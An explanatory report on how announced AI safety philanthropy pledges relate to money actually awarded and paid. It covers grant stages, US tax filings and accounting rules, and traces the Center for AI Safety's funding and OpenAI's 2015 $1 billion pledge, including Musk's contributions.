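# Announced and Paid Funding in AI Safety Philanthropy

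## How does an announced sum become money a researcher can spend?

AI safety philanthropy is private giving to research and policy work meant to prevent AI from causing serious harm. In March 2026, The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reported that the nonprofit, which controls the company behind ChatGPT, planned to spend that amount in 2026. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief.

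That difference does not show that the Foundation broke its promise. It had given itself a year, with more than three months still left, and funders often pay grants in instalments. Not all of the money was for AI safety, since the Foundation also funds disease research and community programmes. To compare an announcement with a payment, a reader has to know what stage the money had reached when it was counted.

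### The stages of a grant

A pledge is a public statement that a donor intends to give a sum, usually without named recipients or a payment schedule. The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), which maintains a standard vocabulary for reporting aid money, defines a pledge as "indicative, non-binding advice" of a commitment to come.

IATI reserves "commitment" for a firm, written obligation to provide a specified amount on particular terms, but donors and journalists also use the word for sums that a funder has merely said it will give. The OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, its programme on reducing AI's risks, but did not say how quickly it would make the grants (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). In IATI's terms, that announcement is closer to a pledge.

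An award is a decision to give a stated sum to a named recipient. Between the pledge and the award, someone has to invite applications, read them and choose recipients. OpenAI promised $50 million for nonprofits in July 2025. By December it had awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 of them and said it would announce the other $9.5 million in the coming months. Awarding four fifths of the money in five months is quick, and these were simple grants that recipients could use however they liked.

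The funder may then pay the whole award at once or in tranches, which are instalments that fall due as time passes or the work progresses. The transfer of money to the grantee is called disbursement. The grantee then spends the money on salaries, computing or equipment, which is the stage that matters to a researcher. A grantee that receives $3 million for three years of work may properly still hold $2 million a year later.

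With some grants, the grantee spends money before the funder pays. The accounting firm KPMG gives a hypothetical example in *FASB clarifies how not-for-profits and others account for grants and similar transactions* (2018). A university wins a three-year grant from the US National Institutes of Health, becomes entitled to the money only as it incurs approved expenses, and forfeits whatever it has not used when the three years end. Total payments under such a grant can permanently fall short of the award even if neither side is at fault.

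Published funding figures come from different points along this path. The two tax forms in the table are public returns that US charities file each year. Public charities file Form 990, and private foundations file Form 990-PF.

| Public figure | Stage it usually records |
|---|---|
| Sum in a press release or headline | Pledge, or a commitment without named recipients |
| Entry in a funder's grant database | Award |
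| Grants on Form 990 | Award or disbursement, depending on the charity's accounting method |
| Grants on Form 990-PF | Both, in separate columns |
| Income in a grantee's accounts | Award, if it carries no conditions; otherwise the part whose conditions the grantee has met |
| Expenses in a grantee's accounts | Spending |

Adding up figures from several funders can also count the same money twice, because some of them fund each other. If a foundation grants $10 million to an intermediary, which passes $9 million on to laboratories, the two grant databases show a total of $19 million. Only $9 million of that is in endpoint grants, meaning grants to those who will spend the money on the work. Passing money through an intermediary that picks the final recipients is called regranting, and it is common in AI safety.

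### Who holds the money before it moves

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Under the US payout rule, it must distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year. The accountants Miranda and Brown explain that the calculation uses the market value of the preceding year's assets, and that a new foundation has until the end of its second year to make its first distribution. They also explain that payments count on a cash basis, so a pledge counts towards the 5% only when the foundation pays it.

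Foundations have some flexibility in when they distribute money. According to *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a guide from the IRS, the US tax authority, a foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects and carry any excess distribution forward for five years. A foundation that still falls short owes a 30% tax on the undistributed amount, and a further 100% if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of an IRS notice.

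The payout rule doesn't require a foundation to honour any particular pledge. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains that a foundation can meet the minimum with any qualifying distribution. A foundation with $2 billion in investments and a $100 million pledge to AI safety could satisfy a year's requirement by giving $100 million to hospitals. Outsiders could at least see this on its Form 990-PF, which itemises grants and which the foundation must make public, according to the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *The 990-PF in a Nutshell*.

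Public charities have no minimum payout. Most raise money from many donors, but the category also includes the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation despite its name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that this status had unsettled other nonprofits, which cannot count on yearly grants from it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, put the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at $167 billion at the end of 2025. A 5 per cent payout on that would be more than $8 billion a year. But nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI equity, so it would have to sell shares or borrow against them to pay grants on that scale.

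A public charity must report its domestic grants on Schedule I of IRS Form 990 and its foreign grants on Schedule F, so a reader who checks only Schedule I will miss a grant to a laboratory in Oxford.

A donor-advised fund is an account inside a public charity, known as the sponsor. Once the donor has paid in, the sponsor has legal control of the money, and the donor keeps what the IRS calls "advisory privileges" over grants and investments. The donor can take the tax deduction at once, but the law sets no deadline for the account to make grants. Somebody who moves $100 million into such an account can therefore truthfully announce an irrevocable gift to charity before any researcher has received a dollar. The grants are also hard to trace, because sponsors report those from all their donor-advised funds as one total, which under the IRS instructions includes transfers within the sponsor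 as well as grants to outside organisations.

A company can give either by endowing a separate foundation, which normally falls under the payout rule and files Form 990-PF, or by running a "fund" that is a line in its own budget. Such a fund has no minimum payout, and the company chooses which grants to disclose.

Some wealthy donors work through a limited liability company, an ordinary business entity that they own. It can make grants, buy shares in start-ups and pay for political work. It has no payout requirement and files no public return, and the donor gets no charitable deduction for putting money into it. Its gifts become public when the donor or the recipient discloses them.

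### Why a five-year award can appear in a single year

US accounting rules separate conditional promises from unconditional ones. According to KPMG, a promise is conditional when the agreement both sets a barrier the recipient must overcome and gives the funder a right to take the money back or stop paying. A performance target or a requirement to raise matching funds can be a barrier, but a routine annual report is not. The recipient's chance of success does not affect the classification. If the wording is still ambiguous after the parties have talked, the accountant generally presumes that the promise is conditional.

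When either feature is missing, the funder owes the money from the day it makes the promise, so it records the full expense at once. The recipient likewise records the full income at once, however many years the payments will take. According to the accounting firm GHJ, a multi-year grant can be unconditional even if the recipient may use each part only in its own year. The IRS has charities that use this method report grants payable in future years at their present value, which is slightly less than the amount promised. With a 5% discount rate, four yearly payments of $15 million, the first of them immediate, come to about $55.8 million instead of $60 million.

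Conditional promises enter the accounts only as the recipient meets the conditions. Until then, the recipient must disclose the total in a note, but KPMG found no specific requirement for the funder to do the same. Many headline pledges are only intentions to give, such as statements the donor can freely withdraw. Under these rules, intentions to give are not promises and never enter the accounts as contributions.

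Readers can compare a foundation's book figures with its cash figures on Form 990-PF. Column (a) should agree with the foundation's financial statements, while column (d) follows the cash method, according to a checklist from the Forum of Regional Associations of Grantmakers (2004).

### An invented example

Suppose a donor announces $100 million for AI safety research over five years. The donor spends the first year hiring staff and choosing recipients, then awards $60 million in year two, $30 million in year three and $10 million in year four. Each award is paid in equal yearly installments ending in year five. The disbursement ratio is the total paid by the end of each year divided by the $100 million announced. The last column ignores discounting.

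| End of year | Awarded to date | Paid to date | Disbursement ratio | Expense recorded that year, if awards are unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 2 | $60m | $15m | 15% | $60m |
| 3 | $90m | $40m | 40% | $30m |
| 4 | $100m | $70m | 70% | $10m |
| 5 | $100m | $100m | 100% | $0 |

At the end of year two, the donor has paid every dollar due, even though two fifths of the time has gone and only 15% of the money has arrived. Only one tranche of $15 million has fallen due, and the donor never promised equal payments in each of the five years. The ratio of money paid to money announced means little without the payment schedule, and where the donor published no schedule, a low early ratio cannot establish a default.

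The donor's accounts can also overstate the money available in year two. They would show $60 million of grant expense, four times what the recipients had received. If each later tranche depended on a research milestone, and the donor could stop paying when a recipient missed it, the accounts would show $15 million for the same awards and payments. A recipient that recorded its entire award as income in year two may report losses in years three to five even if it spends exactly as planned.

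### Four ways a sum can fall short

If choosing recipients took two years instead of one, every row of the table would shift a year later, and the last payment would come in year six. The delay would not reduce the $100 million that recipients get, but a laboratory that had hoped to hire in year two might lose its candidates.

A reduction happens when the donor lowers the total before owing the money, for instance by dropping the $10 million round planned for year four. Under the aid standard, IATI's *Budgets* has publishers enter the reduction as a negative transaction, so that the commitments still add up to the true total. Private donors to AI safety have no duty to keep such a ledger, so they can reduce a pledge without announcing it.

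A donor defaults by failing to pay money that is due under the terms of the promise. If the donor had withheld the second $15 million tranche in year three, the recipients could have called it a default, unless they had missed a milestone on which the payment depended. Default is the most serious of the four charges and the hardest to prove, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a payment was due without reading the grant agreement, which funders rarely publish.

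The remaining gap is one of definition, because the announcer and the reader count different things. In September 2026 OpenAI (the company, not its Foundation) committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) listed AI tools, training and technical aid, and The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefence as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) described "subsidized access" to the company's own products. Such help may benefit a hospital a good deal, but the hospital cannot pay a researcher's salary with it, and providing it may cost OpenAI well under $1 billion.

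### AI safety, AI for good and the main funders

Definitions of the field produce gaps of this last kind. AI safety funding here means money for work on preventing serious harm from AI systems: technical research on making them reliable and controllable, tests for dangerous abilities, and research and advocacy on how governments and companies should govern them. "AI for good" means money for using AI for socially useful ends, or for helping communities adapt to it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore uses of AI in community services, the arts and local journalism, which is clearly AI for good. The foundation's AI resilience programme belongs partly to both categories. The foundation describes it as support for technical solutions that maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks, and it covers biosecurity as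 well as the safety of AI models, so its total is not a figure for AI safety alone.

A small group of funders accounts for most of the philanthropic money in AI safety:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest by a wide margin and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs funds of its own.
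- The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds paid for mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems, and also invests for profit.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports academic research on AI safety beside a larger programme on beneficial uses of AI.
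- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for urgent grants.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects.
- Manifund runs a public platform on which individual regrantors choose the recipients.
- The OpenAI Foundation made its first large grants in AI resilience in 2026.

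## How can an outsider find out what was paid?

Most of these funders publish the grants they award, but few publish when they pay them. To find out what a laboratory received, an outsider has to combine the funders' lists with tax returns, accounts and sometimes court papers, some of which appear more than a year later.

### Grant databases and payout reports

A funder's own database is usually the quickest source. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, recommended grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid most of them. Each entry in Open Philanthropy's database gives the recipient, the purpose, the amount and the month of the award. It has no field for payments, so it doesn't show whether a grant was paid in one transfer or several.

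Funders also revise their entries. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $1,840,000 for eleven doctoral students under April 2022, although the support runs over five years. The foundation calls the sum an estimate that it may update, because tuition costs and exchange rates can change. Open Philanthropy also listed $753,162 for people who had lost their grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. The amount changed in March 2024, according to a note that omits the earlier figure, so a reader who needs it has to find an archived copy of the page.

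Some grants are missing from a funder's database because the funder has not posted them yet. With two months of 2024 left, Open Philanthropy's database listed $28 million in technical AI safety grants for the year, but the funder had approved others that were not yet on its website.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that its donors give the money themselves, often through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tax filings for those grants list the foundation as the payer and omit the donor, such as Jaan Tallinn. One list can also include grants from more than one donor. In late 2023, for example, the fund ran a single round for both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants of its own (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

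Payout reports can be just as vague about dates. The payout report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $982,469 in grants from the Long-Term Future Fund to 18 recipients. They described the report as "substantially delayed", and the page has two payout dates, July 2021 and 2 October 2021. A reader can't tell from either date when a particular grantee got the money.

### US tax returns

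A recipient's Form 990 is the best check on funders' lists, because the recipient has no reason to count money that a donor only hopes to give. The form reports the year's contributions as one total, and public charities do not have to name their donors publicly. It is due in the fifth month after the fiscal year ends, and a routine extension adds six months. A gift that arrives in the first month of the fiscal year can therefore go unreported to the public for 22 months.

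Many recipients never file a full return. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, organisations with less than $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, and the smallest send only an electronic postcard. A university's safety laboratory has no return of its own, and an individual researcher files nothing public. New organisations have few returns. METR, the subject of that ProPublica page, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has one return, for 2024, with contributions of $13,603,035. It began as a project of another charity, the Alignment Research Center, so gifts for its early work would be in that charity's accounts. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* has nine years of returns, enough to compare yearly contributions with a headline pledge.

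Form 990-PF, the return that private foundations file, covers the same money from the payer's side. In its return for July 2022 to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation recorded $369.4 million of grants on its books and paid $320.9 million in cash, a difference of $48.4 million. Its unpaid grants rose from $141.3 million to $188.2 million, which accounts for nearly all of that difference. Using the book figure for payments would overstate them by 15%. These figures cover every cause that Good Ventures supports, including global health and farm animal welfare.

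### UK accounts, open data and court papers

Charities in England and Wales file their accounts with their regulator, the Charity Commission, within ten months of the year's end. The larger ones use accrual accounting, so a multi-year award can appear in a single year, as it can in the United States. Currency conversion can also make a payment hard to match to the accounts. Effective Ventures, a UK charity that had received FTX money, returned $4,246,503.16 to the bankrupt company. Its annual report for the year to June 2023 listed the sum as £3,340,021, according to a passage from the Commission's inquiry that habryka posted on a forum. That implies a rate of about $1.27 to the pound. Converting at $1.20 would give £3.54 million, which doesn't match the reported figure.

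Open data standards could remove much of this work. Publishers using the aid standard IATI record commitments and disbursements as separate dated transactions, so a reader can calculate how much remains unpaid. 360Giving, a standard that many UK grantmakers use, requires the amount awarded but makes the amount disbursed optional, so a funder can comply fully without publishing any payments.

Court papers sometimes contain the best evidence of what was paid, because a bankruptcy estate usually has the payer's own bank records. But these papers exist only when there is a court case, and a motion gives only one side's account.

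### Errors in adding the records up

Regranting causes the largest double counts. In February 2023 Good Ventures awarded $3,150,000 to Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, for regranting. Bergal and colleagues noted that the Long-Term Future Fund had earlier received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding up all three funders' lists would count both sums twice.

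Money can also pass through more than one intermediary. FTX gave $1.5 million to the New Venture Fund, which passed it on to GiveWell, a group that recommends global health charities. GiveWell then directed the money to its top charities. Adding up the three transfers would count the same $1.5 million as $4.5 million. GiveWell later returned $625,000 to the FTX estate under a settlement, so that amount also has to be subtracted from the $1.5 million.

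A reader can avoid counting the same money twice by adding up either the grants to final recipients or the original donors' gifts, but not both. Double counting can also happen without an intermediary. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures publish many of the same grants on separate websites, so adding their databases together counts those grants twice.

Sorting grants by cause is also difficult. The $3,150,000 award covered both the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund for building the effective altruism community, and Good Ventures filed it under "Effective Giving and Careers". A search of the database for AI grants misses it, but counting all of it as AI safety overstates the field's funding. Counting all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million for 2025 would do the same, because only about $29 million was for AI and the rest was for biosecurity, fertility and other causes.

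Lists of donations sometimes include investments. FTX's $500 million for Anthropic, the AI company, bought shares that FTX could later sell, while the Future Fund's $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center was a grant. More than 99% of the combined total is an investment.

Matching pledges can inflate the reported size of an award. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, an unofficial copy of a Survival and Flourishing Fund entry, lists $2 million for a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The underlying figures are a $1,535,000 award and a $500,000 matching pledge. If the match depended on other donors and none gave, the nonprofit would receive about a quarter less than the listed total.

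A funder and a grantee can report different totals for the same year, even when both record every payment correctly, because their fiscal years differ. Good Ventures' year runs from July to June, while many grantees use the calendar year. Payments in August 2022 and May 2023 would fall in the same year for Good Ventures but in different years for such a grantee.

### Tracing one grantee's money

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, began in April 2022, so there are no earlier years to check. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* lists $5,160,000 for general support, awarded in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists a further $1,433,000 in February 2023 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. Good Ventures listed another $4,025,729 in April 2023 and, in October 2023, an "exit grant" of $1,866,559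 meant to cover about a year of operations. The four awards total $12,485,288.

Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, which reproduces figures from the charity's Form 990, shows contributions of $6,658,500 for calendar year 2022. Subtracting the $5,160,000 award leaves about $1.5 million, which might seem to have come from smaller donors.

That is almost certainly wrong. In October 2023 FTX's new managers asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena against CAIS. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), they said in their motion that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates the transfers between May and September. If CAIS recorded them as contributions, all its other donors combined gave at most $158,500 that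 year.

The balance sheet supports this, because it listed no grants receivable at the end of December. It would have listed $5,160,000 if CAIS had counted the November award as income before the money came. CAIS also could not have been treating FTX's money as a debt, because its liabilities were only $100,114. So the award very probably entered CAIS's accounts in 2023. The records don't show the reason for the delay. Perhaps the two sides signed the agreement after December, or the award carried a condition.

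An outsider can next check the funders' tax returns. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* and Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compile grants to the center from those returns, both show Good Ventures grants of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729. These match two of the awards to the dollar. Grantable lists both under 2023. Cause IQ added the larger one in July 2024, about 20 months after the award.

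Comparing awards and payments year by year is misleading. None of the 2022 award seems to have been paid in 2022, while the $9,185,729 paid in 2023 was 125% of the awards dated that year. Across both years, the traced payments are 74% of the awards.

The missing 26% consists of two awards. The February 2023 award may have come through another payer. Grantable lists $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023, enough to include the award, but the listing does not show whose account the money came from. The exit grant fell in Good Ventures' next fiscal year, and Grantable may not have processed that year's tax return. These records contain no evidence that Good Ventures withheld either payment, but they do not prove that it paid.

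A close match between two figures can also mislead. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* copies a $1 million award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee in 2024, and Longterm Wiki lists a further $22,000 from two other donors that year. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds that fund's account, paid the Center for AI Safety $1,050,540 in 2024. The awards and the payment may be unrelated, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund states that its Initiative Committee grants go through a separate entity, SFC.

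When the records are incomplete, a reader can still estimate a range for the total paid. The lower bound is the total that court filings or funders' tax returns record as paid, excluding possible duplicates. The upper bound is the total of all listed awards, assuming that funders paid every one and that no entries overlap.

| CAIS, 2022 to 2024 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| FTX transfers in 2022 | $6,500,000 | $6,500,000 |
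| Other contributions on the 2022 return | $0 | $158,500 |
| Payments that Grantable found in funders' returns, 2023–2024 | $12,992,671 | $12,992,671 |
| Founders Pledge grant that only Cause IQ lists | $0 | $909,000 |
| Two Good Ventures awards with no traced payment | $0 | $3,299,559 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund awards, 2024 | $0 | $1,022,000 |
| Total | $19,492,671 | $24,881,730 |

The upper figure is the most these sources could have given CAIS. CAIS's total income could be higher, because gifts made directly by individuals don't appear in any funder's tax return. Any money CAIS gave back to FTX would have to be subtracted from both totals.

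Grantable's figure includes a $360,869 subaward from Georgetown University and $190,000 from Manifold for Charity, the organisation behind Manifund. Both belong in CAIS's receipts, but a total for the whole field would count them twice if it already included the original donors' grants. CAIS's lobbying and policy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, files its own return. Siviq lists the arm's 2024 revenue as $3,577,153, which belongs in the table only if CAIS received it first.

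### Adjusting the ratio for a promised schedule

When the donor has published a schedule, a fairer measure than the plain disbursement ratio counts only the part of the announced sum that should have arrived by then:

**Schedule-adjusted ratio = total paid by a date ÷ total due by that date**

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Equal yearly payments would be $1,111,110 each. If the university had received two of them by the end of the second year, the plain ratio of money paid to money announced would be 40%, but the adjusted ratio, which compares money paid with money due by then, would be 100%. If only one had arrived, the ratios would be 20% and 50%, and the adjusted ratio would suggest a late payment.

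However, a grant announced as "over five years" is not necessarily paid in equal instalments. If $500,000 was due in each of the first two years, a payment of $2,222,220 by the end of the second year would give an adjusted ratio of 222%. If the full sum was due at the start, the same payment would give 40%. Anyone who assumes equal instalments should say so and show how much the ratio changes under other plausible schedules. If the funder has since revised the total, the ratio should be calculated against both the original and current totals, because a reduced pledge can otherwise look fully paid.

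The Good Ventures awards to CAIS have no published payment dates, so an outsider can calculate only the plain ratio of money paid to money announced. That ratio was between 74% and 100% at the end of 2024. The same limit applies to the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment.

Some promises have no meaningful ratio of paid to promised money. The donor may not have named a sum, may be giving software credits instead of cash, or may have paid into a donor-advised fund. Instalments may depend on milestones that outsiders cannot check. Before the first instalment falls due, the adjusted formula would divide by zero, so the correct entry is "nothing due yet", not 0%.

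## What became of the $1 billion announced for OpenAI in 2015?

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company with nine funders. They were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research, a nonprofit that grew out of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. The founders wrote, "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," and said they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

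The founders gave no amount for any single funder, no payment dates and no conditions, so the $1 billion was effectively a pledge. Some journalists made it sound firmer. Fortune (2015) referred to "the $1 billion donated", as if the funders had already paid it.

### What the donors gave

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists the gifts it received in each of five years. The figure for 2021 comes from TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI*, a May 2023 investigation of the nonprofit's early funding.

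| Year | Gifts received | Running total as a share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | 1.4% |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | 4.7% |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | 13.1% |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | 13.3% |
| 2021 | $3,066 | 13.3% |

Donors had therefore given $133.2 million by the end of 2021, or 13.3% of a $1 billion pledge that had no schedule. The 2020 return lists no pledges receivable at the end of the year, which suggests that OpenAI had received all the gifts recorded by then and that no donor still owed it money under an unconditional promise. Conditional promises would not appear there.

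The first year's total had only two parts. YC.org, a charity associated with Altman, gave OpenAI $10 million that it had received from Musk's foundation, and Altman forgave a loan worth $3,784,637 with interest. TechCrunch traced much of the rest through other organisations' filings. The table combines its findings with the total for Musk that a court later accepted.

| Donor | Known giving to 2021 | Among the nine funders? |
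|---|---|---|
| Musk | About $38 million, including office rent | Yes |
| Hoffman, through his foundation | $11 million | Yes |
| Altman | $3.8 million | Yes |
| Amazon | Cloud computing; at least $800,000 together with Microsoft | Yes |
| Infosys, Brockman, Livingston | Amounts undisclosed | Yes |
| Thiel | No recorded gift | Yes |
| YC Research | Nothing | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million | No |
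| Unknown donor or donors, through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $30 million | Unknown |

About $19 million of the $133.2 million has no identified source. Some of it may have come from the founders who would not disclose their gifts, or from six board members who joined after Musk left. OpenAI says all six became donors.

The 13.3% overstates how much of the pledge the nine funders paid, because it includes money from donors who had pledged nothing in 2015. Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million separately in 2017 and paid it in three yearly gifts of $10 million. Subtracting that money leaves at most $103.2 million from the nine, or 10.3% of the pledge. Gifts traceable to Musk, Hoffman and Altman total about $53 million, or 5.3%.

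### How the founders chose the figure

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Musk told them to announce much more "to avoid sounding hopeless". The longer text in Fortune (2024) compares OpenAI with Google and Facebook. Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and wrote, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

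OpenAI released the email while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to choose messages that embarrassed him. But Musk later conceded the central point in court, and a live trial report used his words as its headline: *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

The email shows that the founders multiplied their target by ten because of how the smaller number would sound, but not that they thought the larger one was false. Musk could afford to make up a large shortfall, and he had told them he would. The public announcement did not mention his offer, so readers could not know how much of the billion depended on him. By OpenAI's count, other donors gave a little over $90 million. Taken literally, the offer would have left Musk to provide about $900 million, although he had set no date for it.

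The launch announcement attributed the $1 billion commitment to all nine funders, but later accounts often attribute it to Musk alone. The Tribune cited reports that Musk had "reneged on a $1 billion planned donation", and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) also described the commitment as his. Musk made his larger personal promise privately to his co-founders.

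Announcing a large total can help attract the support it describes. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Google would want to know that the laboratory could still pay salaries in five years, and a donor may prefer a project that others will keep funding. But a joint total with no individual shares also lets each funder assume that somebody else will pay. Musk came to think this had happened. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that "there are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed".

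Nobody has shown how much money or talent the $1 billion announcement attracted. Open Philanthropy, the largest identified donor after Musk, said it was giving to reduce the risks of AI.

### How much Musk gave

In March 2023, Musk posted that he had donated "~$100M" to OpenAI, as Fortune (2023) reported, and a week later he called it "the first $100M". TechCrunch showed that he could not have given that much. It found $75.8 million from other donors, which left at most $57.4 million from Musk, and could confidently trace only about $15 million to him. In May, several weeks after TechCrunch sent these findings to his representative, Musk told CNBC that the figure was "on the order of $50 million".

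Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit put his contributions at more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, according to *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'Flagrant Breaches' of Contract*. OpenAI answered that it had received less than $45 million from him. In April 2026, after the judge told him to answer the question, Musk testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

The last figure is the best supported, because the court had reached about the same total from documents in evidence. Its pretrial ruling, available on FindLaw, describes gifts of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Subtracting the rent from the last figure leaves $25.3 million, or about five quarterly gifts.

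Outsiders had struggled to trace this money because Musk gave it indirectly, first through YC.org while OpenAI waited for its tax-exempt status, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. TechCrunch had found $7.8 million going from Fidelity's charity to OpenAI, but could not tell whether any of it was Musk's.

In Brockman's notes, Musk also says he had not expected to provide 70% of OpenAI's cash. His $25.3 million was 54% of what OpenAI received in 2016 and 2017 combined. He was speaking in early November, before the year's last gifts, so his estimate may have been more accurate at the time.

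### Why he stopped

By the summer of 2017, Musk and the other founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money for computing. OpenAI says Musk demanded majority ownership, initial control of the board and the chief executive job. It also says that he withheld funding during the negotiations and that Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations.

OpenAI (2024) published the emails that ended the talks. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over a future AI system. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they firmly committed to staying, and that otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up.

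Musk gave the jury a similar reason. He said he began to lose trust in the team around 2017, and that his co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed and wanted as much of the for-profit as possible for themselves.

The payment dates complicate both accounts. AP reported that Musk gave his roughly $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Those dates can't be right for the rent, which he paid until 2020. If they are right for the quarterly gifts, the gifts had already stopped about four months before the September email announcing the halt.

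Musk also testified that he gave more than $10 million after his co-founders assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. If the rent was paid at an even rate, it came to about $10.6 million from June 2017 to September 2020, so most of those later gifts may have been rent.

In May 2026 the judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure, after an advisory jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The dismissal was based on that deadline and settled nothing about the 2015 pledge. Whether a donor's pledge is legally binding is also a separate question from the one Musk sued over.

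### Was the $1 billion inflated?

Gifts in kind do little to close the gap. Musk gave Tesla cars worth $248,295, which OpenAI passed on to employees as pay, and Nvidia gave a computer worth $129,000, which TechCrunch had already counted among other donors' gifts. Rent is the only large item, and it may already be in the $133.2 million if Musk's donor-advised funds sent OpenAI the money. If he paid the landlord directly, OpenAI may have left it out of its gifts, since the tax form has a separate line for donated use of facilities. Adding all $12.7 million would raise the ratio from 13.3% to 14.6%.

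Musk also told the jury that his reputation, contacts and credibility were worth more than $100 million to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. These may well have been valuable, but they don't count toward the $1 billion because the funders had announced a sum of money.

OpenAI's change of structure is a better explanation for the low total. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm that could offer investors a limited return. People who wanted to fund the work could now buy a stake in it, and gifts to the nonprofit almost stopped after that year. Hoffman's foundation invested $50 million, more than four times what it had donated. Microsoft invested about $1 billion in July 2019, roughly half of it in credits for its own cloud service. Microsoft expected something in return, so its money does not count towards the 2015 pledge, but it helps explain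 why the donors felt less need to pay.

The founders had also warned that they would spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money at first. Three years after the launch, donors had given $96.9 million, roughly what a reader of that warning would have expected. Judged by that warning alone, the low early payments were not a sign of a broken promise.

But the warning was about how fast OpenAI would spend. It implied that the rest of the money would be available when OpenAI needed it, yet less than two years later Hoffman had to cover the salaries. Brockman's notes estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, or 15% of the announced sum. Donors gave a third of that amount. Over the same winter, the founders looked for new donors and considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion. They would hardly have needed short-term money for salaries if the nine funders had been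 ready to provide the $1 billion.

OpenAI was not always short of money. Brockman also wrote in November 2017 that more money would not speed up the work at that point, and Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough for about two years.

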